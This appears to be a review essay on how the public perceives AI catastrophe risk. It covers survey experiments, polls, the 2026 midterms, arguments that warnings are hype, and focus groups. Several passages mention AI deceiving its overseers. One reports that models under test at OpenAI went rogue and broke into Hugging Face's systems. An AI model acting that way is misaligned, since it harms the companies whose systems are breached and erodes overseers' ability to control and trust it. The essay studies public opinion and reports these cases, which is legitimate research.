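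| Experiment | People | What the description varied | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Autonomy raised it (*d* = 0.28) | No clear effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Sentience raised it (*d* = 0.32) | Sentience raised it (*d* = 0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Autonomy raised it, sentience had no clear effect | Sentience lowered it, autonomy had no clear effect |
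| 4 | 1,451 | Both, without using the words "autonomy" and "sentience" | Autonomy raised it slightly, sentience had no clear effect | No clear effect of either |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where the description left out autonomy. Readers seem to have assumed that a sentient AI would be autonomous, since those who read that Corion had feelings also rated it as far more autonomous (*d* = 1.64). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience may seem threatening mainly because of this assumption. The public mood may also have changed, since they ran the third experiment after ChatGPT's release.

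In a meta-analysis of all four experiments, sentience had a larger average effect (*d* = 0.90) than autonomy (*d* = 0.70). The average covers seven outcomes, including how much of a mind people saw in Corion and how well they thought AI deserved to be treated. Sentience had very large effects on some of these, so its larger average doesn't mean that it frightens people more. Autonomy influenced perceived harm more reliably.

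The lack of an effect on bans is only weak evidence that autonomy doesn't influence support for them. In the first experiment, people who saw more harm in AI also tended to support bans (a correlation of 0.51). Even if seeing harm were the whole cause of that support, a rise of 0.28 in perceived harm would raise support by only about 0.51 × 0.28 = 0.14. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes around 1,600 people. The fourth experiment had close to that many, but autonomy's effect on perceived harm was less than half as large, so any resulting effect on bans would have been smaller still. The questions also fit Corion poorly, as one asked about banning AI-enhanced humans.

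These experiments bear only indirectly on the programmed and learned models, because a programmed machine can start on its own, as an alarm clock does, and a trained one can wait for input, as a language model can. But the Corion that waits for its next calculation resembles the machine that believers in the programmed model describe, and the one that abandons its task resembles what believers in the learned model fear. Describing that difference shifted opinion modestly. The ratings covered harm in general, so someone thinking of lost jobs could have given the same answer as someone thinking of extinction.

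Making AI seem more human can also have the opposite effect. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use versions of a financial advice chatbot designed to seem human to different degrees. People who found the chatbot more human-like trusted it more, and those who trusted it more saw less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew little about finance, seeing the chatbot as human-like went with seeing less risk, but among those who knew a lot it went with seeing more.

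The researchers assigned people to a chatbot design, but their analysis relies on how human the chatbot seemed to each person, which they couldn't assign. Some of the link may therefore reflect the sort of person who readily sees human qualities in machines. The risk they studied was also losing money on bad advice, and they didn't ask whether people who come to trust a friendly chatbot with their savings also become calmer about AI in general.

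### Whether correcting the picture changes the fear

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to testing what happens when people learn how AI works. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. Some participants in its focus groups and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. Hearing that AI isn't conscious seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control.

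This doesn't fit well with the idea that the learned model leads to alarm. Finding patterns in data is a simple description of learning, yet people who heard it became calmer. The denial of consciousness probably calmed them. They may have taken it to mean that AI can't act for itself, just as the readers in Pauketat's second experiment took feelings to imply autonomy. But the expert account of loss of control doesn't require consciousness, so being told that AI isn't conscious doesn't show that the danger is small. A system could deceive its overseers without feeling anything, in the same way that a chess program can trap an opponent without wanting to win.

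FrameWorks tested these messages because it wants the public to think about biased AI in policing, health care and child welfare, and it treats fears of an AI takeover as a distraction. It counted the belief that AI can become conscious as a misconception, although Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which most experts think AI sentience is possible.

The evidence for the recommendations is more modest than the focus groups suggest. The FrameWorks Institute first tested five definitions on 250 people, who answered nine questions about AI before and after reading one of them. Their answers improved, but there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice. Only 21% said their understanding had changed. The focus groups involved 36 people.

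FrameWorks then ran three larger survey experiments on 7,867 adults in 2022 and 2023, in which some people read a short message and a control group read nothing. Two of the messages described the people who choose the data, design the system and check the results. These messages lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with the control group, but only one reduction was statistically significant. None of the questions measured fear of catastrophe.

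No experiment appears to have taught people that AI is trained instead of programmed and then measured how likely, near or worrying they thought a catastrophe was. It is therefore untested whether believing AI is programmed causes people to dismiss the risk. The link is plausible, and some people give that belief as their reason for not worrying, but Rethink Priorities warned that people may supply such reasons after the fact.

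To test whether believing that AI is programmed makes people less worried, a researcher would need at least two accurate explanations of how AI works. One group could read that nobody wrote the system's behaviour and that its makers can't fully predict it. Another could read that the system is a computer process that finds patterns in data. Both explanations correct the belief that AI is programmed, but the first sounds alarming and the second reassuring. A third group could read about something else. If both explanations raised concern compared with the third group, the belief that AI is programmed probably keeps people calm. If concern rose after one and fell after the other, the tone of the explanation would matter more than the fact that AI learns.

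## Distance in time and competition with other worries

Changing what someone believes about AI may have little effect on what they do if disbelief wasn't what kept them from acting. In The Argument's poll of American voters in early summer 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

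That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI among their top two issues. They make up roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else who ranked AI that highly. The Argument rounds its figures, so the real gap could be zero. Expecting AI to end humanity apparently made voters hardly more likely to prioritise it. Most of the 6% who ranked it highly must have had some other reason, such as fear for their jobs.

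The list of top issues measures salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds and counts when they vote or act, not what they believe about it. The list has only two places, so a voter who worries most about her rent and her father's nursing home gives the same answer whether AI would have come third or thirtieth.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, worries that only a crisis would make AI salient. Consistent with that worry, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI.

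### AI among other causes of extinction

AI trails other threats even when people compare only possible causes of human extinction, so its low rank against concerns like nursing homes may not be only because people put everyday problems first. In August 2025, 1,128 American adults picked up to three likely causes of human extinction for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Cause | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
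|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 61% | 56% |
| Climate change | 34% | 49% | 26% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 20% | 31% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 13% | 24% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 15% | 13% | 19% |

Two months earlier, 43% had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so most of them probably ranked other dangers higher. The limit on how many causes people could pick doesn't fully explain this. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208%, and 10% of people answered "don't know", so the rest picked about 2.3 causes each on average. Many who left AI out could have added it.

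AI does somewhat better when people have to think of the causes of extinction themselves. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) reports a survey that asked 300 Americans from the online panel Prolific to list three events that could cause extinction within 100 years. The 24% are those who mentioned AI, robots or computers. People on online panels may know more about AI than most, and the post describes its method as rough.

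### Explanations borrowed from other hazards

Psychologists have several explanations for why people neglect a danger whose existence they accept. Most of the evidence comes from other subjects.

| Explanation | Main source of evidence | Evidence on AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distance | Climate change | Direct tests are hard to find |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Number series and finance | No direct test |
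| Avoiding thoughts of death | Laboratory studies, cancer care, advertising | No direct test, and some results fit badly |
| Insensitivity to the number of victims | Wildlife and disaster aid | Indirect |
| Limited capacity for worry | Climate change | Experiments on a related question found little sign of it |

Psychological distance is the sense that something is remote from oneself. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that an event seems remote if it is far off in time or space, happens to other people, or may never happen, and that people think about remote events more abstractly. An AI catastrophe could seem remote because of its timing and uncertainty, though it would hardly happen only to other people. Climate researchers have tried to make warming feel closer, for instance by describing local effects, with mixed results. The "not yet" answers that Rethink Priorities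 collected in 2023 fit the theory, but they also fit a simple judgement about dates, since someone who expects extinction in 2400 can rank it below this year's hospital waiting lists without being biased.

Underestimating how fast AI will improve could make the danger look further off than it is. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people find scenarios of rapid AI progress unrealistic because they have a poor feel for exponential growth. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete takes a person one hour today, and that this length doubles every six months. In a year it will be four hours. Someone who expects another three hours every year would predict 16 hours after five years, but ten doublings give 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. The forecast of 16 hours is a mistake only if the doubling continues, though.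 Experts dispute whether it will, and a person who expects AI progress to slow may understand exponential growth well.

The same paper relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. People might therefore notice a warning that everyone will die and then push it away. The theory is in doubt, since 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments and found no effect. It also can't easily explain why AI ranks below nuclear war, which tops YouGov's list and is at least as strong a reminder of death. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss this difficulty in a footnote on *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with changing public opinion. They explain that audiences then knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities, so they could relate the film to their own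 lives. But that explanation depends on personal reference points, a separate part of the argument, and gives fear of death little role. Asteroids also outrank AI though nobody has lived through a catastrophic impact, perhaps because dinosaurs and films make one easy to picture.

People can be insensitive to the number of victims, so their concern barely grows as the toll rises. In an American experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond at all similarly to human deaths, a disaster that kills everyone may concern them little more than one that kills a million. But Coleman and colleagues' experiment, in which people considered a threatened city first, suggests that people can take scale into account when a question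 prompts them to, at least for extinction in general.

The psychologist Elke Weber has described people's capacity for worry as a finite pool, so that more concern about one thing leaves less for others. A study of Argentine farmers found that those who grew more worried about the climate worried less about politics. But British researchers who surveyed the same people before and during the first months of COVID-19 found no fall in their concern about climate change, though the pandemic should have reduced it if worry were finite.

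Helplessness could also keep people who believe in the risk from acting on it. Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, interviewed 13 people in fields such as finance, technology and public administration, using an imagined cyberattack that disrupted daily life. Participants often felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable. The sample was tiny, there was no comparison group, and the scenario fell far short of catastrophe. Still, resignation could explain why some voters expect extinction but don't vote on the issue, since people seldom choose a candidate over something they think no candidate can stop.

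### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these biases at work on AI. Their survey of 1,063 Americans, on 20 and 21 October 2025, tested which warnings appeal to people. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages. For each question, they picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person saw each message about three times.

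Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers have a stake in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to mobilise the public over AI risk. Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. But the result supports a strategy Seismic already favoured. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United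 States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The foundation hopes that pressure over these concerns will lead to safety tests and audits that also reduce catastrophic risks.

Asking people to pick the best and worst of four messages stops them from calling everything persuasive. But some theme must then come last, even if every message would win signatures, so the survey shows that extinction is a weaker appeal than jobs but not that it is weak. With three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also pull down a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning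 that people chose the other two as best and worst about equally often. Respondents were also only predicting their own behaviour, since nobody had to sign anything.

The weapons theme did better than existential risk, though the paper calls its engagement modest. Both themes are plainly about mass death, so an aversion to death alone would not explain the difference. Perhaps people respond to familiar ways of dying. That would fit the lead of nuclear war in YouGov's list and the Quinnipiac poll, in which more Americans named human misuse than autonomous AI as their greater fear.

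### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings fear that a dramatic future danger distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

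The researchers randomly assigned people to see five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

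The first experiment, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. Headlines about catastrophe raised their rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 on a five-point scale. The headlines also raised the rating for present harms by 0.18, whereas distraction would have lowered it. In the second experiment, in May, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, the headlines lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051).

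The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans in June, found no such fall. The estimated change was a rise of 0.11, and the reported *p*-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40. A drop as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely among Americans, though a small one remains possible. The experiment included no Britons, so we can't tell from it whether the earlier fall came from them.

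Across the groups, people rated present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than catastrophe, and AI as more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, even though catastrophe threatens humanity as a whole. Insensitivity to the number of victims would produce that result. So would a ten-point scale, since someone who rates mass unemployment a nine can rate catastrophe only one point higher.

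Hoes and Gilardi measured people's reactions immediately after they read a handful of headlines, so their results can't show what years of such coverage do. Their main measures also didn't make people choose between the two kinds of risk, as a minister who can pass only one bill must. Critics who speak of distraction often mean this competition for officials' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

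### The reasoned case for ranking AI catastrophe low

There are good arguments that a clear-headed person could rank the danger of AI below other worries, so a low ranking is not necessarily a sign of bias. One is that work on the danger may do little to reduce it. Suppose a government could save 50 lives by spending a sum on road safety, or spend the same sum on AI safety research. If the research cut the chance of everyone dying by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 lives on average. If it cut the chance by one in a billion, it would save about eight. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, and someone who doubts that research on today's systems will help control very different future ones can reasonably choose road safety.

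Another argument is that present harms have victims who need help now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to treating extinction as the most important AI risk because this puts the fears of wealthy countries ahead of suffering in poorer ones. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which predates today's chatbots. It also cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated but accepted that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out.

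The claim that talk of extinction harms other causes needs more support than critics usually give it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues against one version, that such talk distracts from real harms by feeding hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did attract money, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a distraction.

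In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a strong argument against dropping the subject, but a weaker one against someone who takes the risk seriously and ranks it below other dangers. The principle also rules out ignoring pandemics and nuclear war, and it doesn't show how to divide a budget among these risks.

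A person who gives extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance can cite the low odds as a reason to put other worries first, but the voters in The Argument's poll who called it likely can't. To be consistent, they would need to believe that the danger is far off, that nothing useful can be done yet, or that voting is the wrong tool. Some probably do, but the poll didn't cover those beliefs.

### What the 2026 midterms revealed about salience

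*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't show a rise from the 6% in The Argument's poll five months earlier, because voters could name only two top issues in that poll but could call any number of things a major factor in the exit poll, which also combined AI with data centres. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that larger shares cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement and would presumably welcome an election about AI, yet they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

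Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports earlier polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. AI could outrank all three and still be a top-two issue for very few voters if most were thinking about prices.

The clearest public anger was about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most Republicans objected too, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for many of them the objection didn't outweigh party loyalty. Local ballot measures let voters oppose data centres without abandoning their party, and Gage counts 40 of 41 that went against the industry.

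Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, concludes that the 2026 midterms were not "the AI election" and that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives the issue more weight, reporting that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. Both accounts are compatible with a real rise in AI's salience, but neither is evidence that more people were voting on the risk of catastrophe. Campaigns against data centres because they are noisy and might raise electricity bills are about concrete, local concerns.

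Politicians' attention may rise faster than voters'. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells companies to expect more congressional oversight and to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. WilmerHale is a law firm that sells help with such inquiries, but Hashim, who doesn't, also expects Congress to act. He thinks a bill requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models could pass within months, though the president would still have to sign it. So voters who were thinking mostly about prices, corruption and a war may have elected a Congress that does more about AI catastrophe than they asked for.

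## Who gives the warning, and when it is heard as hype

Those voters can check the price of eggs or see a data centre for themselves, but few can examine the risk of an AI catastrophe. Almost everyone with an opinion about it got the idea from somebody else, such as a chief executive, scientist, journalist or screenwriter, so they have to judge the speaker as well as the claim. Some of the most prominent speakers are getting rich from AI.

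A warning is good evidence to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet if there were no danger. Suppose a woman gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance and then hears a warning from the head of an AI company. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he would warn people if the danger were real, but a 60% chance that he would do so anyway, because it makes his product sound impressive. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be

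(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 6.6%

Suppose that one of the executive's researchers resigns to give the same warning. The listener thinks there is a 2% chance that any given researcher would do this if the danger were real, and a 0.2% chance if it weren't. The same calculation raises her estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to 34%. The numbers are invented, but a listener who thinks of executives as salesmen has good reason to give the executive's warning little weight and take the researcher's seriously, even if they use identical words.

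### Why a company might advertise its own danger

A company that warns its product could end humanity is also claiming to have built the most powerful product in history. According to Nolan's Fortune report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic was reportedly heading in September for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Investors will accept such valuations more easily if they expect AI to become far more capable than it is today, and the warnings rest on the same expectation. An executive who talks about extinction also gets attention from presidents and newspapers that he wouldn't get by announcing ordinary software. And if a frightened government allows only licensed companies to build powerful AI, the companies already in front can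 best afford the licence.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself and so spreads them. In *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, a 2023 article for business managers, he grouped OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter had just called for a pause in AI development. Altman was promising a revolution and the institute was warning of a threat to humanity, but in Vinsel's view both were promoting "feverish visions" with little connection to what businesses could reliably do with the tools. Even a sincere campaigner can add to the hype, because warning people that AI may soon overpower them also tells them that it is extremely powerful.

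In 2026, a contributor to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, applied the idea to the leading AI companies. The contributor pointed out that the executives who signed letters about extinction were racing to build the technology they warned about, and that companies announced safety frameworks alongside new products.

The best support for the part of the argument about rules comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They object to restricting who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it, because this would reduce competition and leave many products depending on a few models, so that one flaw could affect all of them. Neither this objection nor their case against the warnings depends on anyone's motives.

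Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Measurements can't settle the chance of a nuclear war, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction from AI, because there is no record of similar events, like the one car insurers use, and no exact model, like the one poker players use. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they have since explained that they want people to stop treating AI as an exception to everything known about technology, and that they didn't mean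 "normal" to understate the challenge of adapting to it.

### Warnings that are harder to explain as marketing

The fear that AI could cause human extinction is older than the companies' sales pitch. Nolan, writing in Fortune (2026), describes how AI researchers and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) discussed it for years before senators would. Companies can't have invented the idea to sell chatbots, though they may have found it useful later. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of AI. The academics among them had no product to advertise, although they may have liked feeling that their field was important.

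Other people gave something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began warning about the technology he had helped to create. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. In *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC7, Coxon accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Nolan adds that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but felt they had to win the race because their rivals would be less careful. It is hard to see this as marketing, because a former employee was calling Anthropic irresponsible a month or so before it hoped to sell shares to the public. A sceptic can reply that Coxon also predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" in his posts, which is the kind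 of claim Vinsel objects to hearing from critics.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior people were more worried, and that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development.

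Employees like these probably own shares, so they could gain from hype as much as their bosses do. But a slowdown would cost them money, and it is hard to see asking for one as salesmanship. Their seniority is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who think AI could kill everyone may join the companies that talk about it most and rise there.

Resignations are also somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because the public hears only about the people who leave. The woman above assumed that in a world without danger, each researcher has a 0.2% chance of resigning in alarm. If AI companies employed 5,000 researchers, about ten would resign even in that world, and the newspapers would cover all ten. She would be wrong to jump to 34% on hearing about one of them. She would learn more from the number who resign, and from whether colleagues who stay agree with them. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic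 researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, a longer version of the Associated Press report, notes that both companies had already seen high-profile resignations over safety. Nolan thought this one was different because serving staff supported it.

The companies' conduct on regulation can suggest either that their warnings are sincere or that they are self-serving. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some opponents of a California AI safety bill in 2024 were companies protecting their own interests, which counts against the view that the industry talks about danger in order to get regulated. But the companies may want the prestige of a dangerous product without the regulation. Hashim, in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, finds the policy proposals of Anthropic's chief executive far too timid for someone who believes that extreme danger is close, and says this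 makes it easy to dismiss Amodei as another executive trying to shape the rules in his own favour. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is bolder and argues for deliberately slowing the growth in AI's abilities. SmarterArticles recounts that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all endorsed it. This could be a sincere change of course, or it could suit leading companies to slow down together while they keep their lead.

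Those who call the warnings hype are right that companies have something to gain from sounding dangerous. That is a good reason to give the companies' warnings little weight, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal. People who sell smoke alarms also have a motive for talking about fires, and fires are real. There is good evidence that many insiders believe what they say, including some with a lot to lose, and insiders know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but they could still all be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to all such numbers applies to Hubinger's 10%, and also to any confident figure close to zero.

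### Distrust does not always lead to dismissal

If people mostly reasoned as the hype argument suggests, those who distrust AI companies would tend to dismiss the risk. Such distrust is widespread. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% trusted them a lot.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. The question covers banks, shops and employers as well as AI developers, so it measures something different from Quinnipiac's, despite the similar totals. The change was largest among adults aged 18 to 29. In that group, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

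Yet in the same Quinnipiac poll 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% distrust the people building AI, at least 47% of Americans must be both concerned and distrustful. Many may be worried partly because they distrust the builders. Miners can believe a mine owner who admits that his mine could collapse, and think worse of him for still sending men down it. In a Public First poll for Politico in mid-September, about half thought that the AI leaders giving the warnings believed them. If the two polls are comparable, at least about a quarter of Americans think these leaders believe their own warnings and still don't trust them.

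Distrust of the companies can therefore push a person towards dismissal or alarm. People who think executives exaggerate will discount the warning, but those who think executives cut corners will discount the reassurance that usually comes with it, and may end up more frightened than if a neutral scientist had spoken.

### Famous names and a real break-in

The research firm Engagious tested both kinds of appeal on American focus groups using dial tests, in which people turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they are reacting to each passage. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the other on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

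The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software for others. According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that AI models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story strongly persuaded both liberals and conservatives, and that warnings about future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

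The two scripts differed in other ways, though. Engagious also replaced an unpopular argument that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The full story of the break-in also came out between the two rounds, so the public mood may have shifted. Engagious doesn't report group sizes or scores, and focus groups are usually small. The result is a good lead about what persuades people, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives and how much from the story that replaced them.

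Conservatives' indifference to the executives is a little surprising, since Gallup found that Republicans trust businesses with AI more than other groups do (35%, down from 41%). Perhaps people who trust a business to be responsible see no reason to fear what it makes. The focus groups can't confirm that, and Engagious asked about three particular men, one of them unusually political.

Participants in August kept mentioning films, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People who reject the warning sometimes call it science fiction, but these participants made the same comparison while becoming more worried. A film may make the danger easier to picture, and a real case may keep the comparison from making the danger seem fictional. The script's mention of Hollywood probably prompted some of the mentions of films.

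In the July results, participants supported all six safety measures that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the measures may not lose much support if a message fails to convince people of the danger.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more detailed warning can also change people's views, at least briefly. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 and found that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, so he doesn't sell AI, though he does have a cause to promote. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

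The 20-point jump makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of the range containing the middle answer as the median. The median therefore jumped from 50% to 70% when the middle answer crossed 60%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the audience (54 of 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

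| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect if the arguments caused the change, since the arguments were new only to them. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people.

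The audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience was also asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, while the researchers were not. Only 89 of the about 180 people who attended could be matched across both surveys. People who disliked the talk may have left without filling in the second form. Those who stayed had just listened to a persuasive speaker and may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

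Since everyone heard the same speaker, the study can't show whether Soares's position mattered. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to hear the same talk attributed to the head of an AI company, someone who had resigned from one, or a professor with no connection to the industry.

### Social amplification, and what an accident signals

Most people who hear a warning get it at third or fourth hand, after journalists, politicians and friends have retold it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a framework for this process, which they called the social amplification of risk. In this framework, signals from an event, or from a report about one, pass through "stations" such as scientists, newspapers, government agencies, campaign groups or circles of friends. Each station selects some of the signals, interprets them and passes them on.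 A station can make a hazard seem larger by repeating, dramatising or publicly disputing it, or smaller by ignoring it.

People then act on the version that reaches them. They might stop buying a product, sue its maker or demand a law. Their reactions also become news, and the effects spread to companies that had nothing to do with the original event.

Slovic had already explained, in his 1987 article on risk perception, why some accidents set this off and others don't. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains and expect occasional crashes. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign that something worse is coming. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but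 led to stricter, more expensive regulation of the whole nuclear industry and hardened public opposition to nuclear power. Slovic found that accidents are the strongest signals when the hazard scores high on both dread and unknown risk, as an AI catastrophe probably would.

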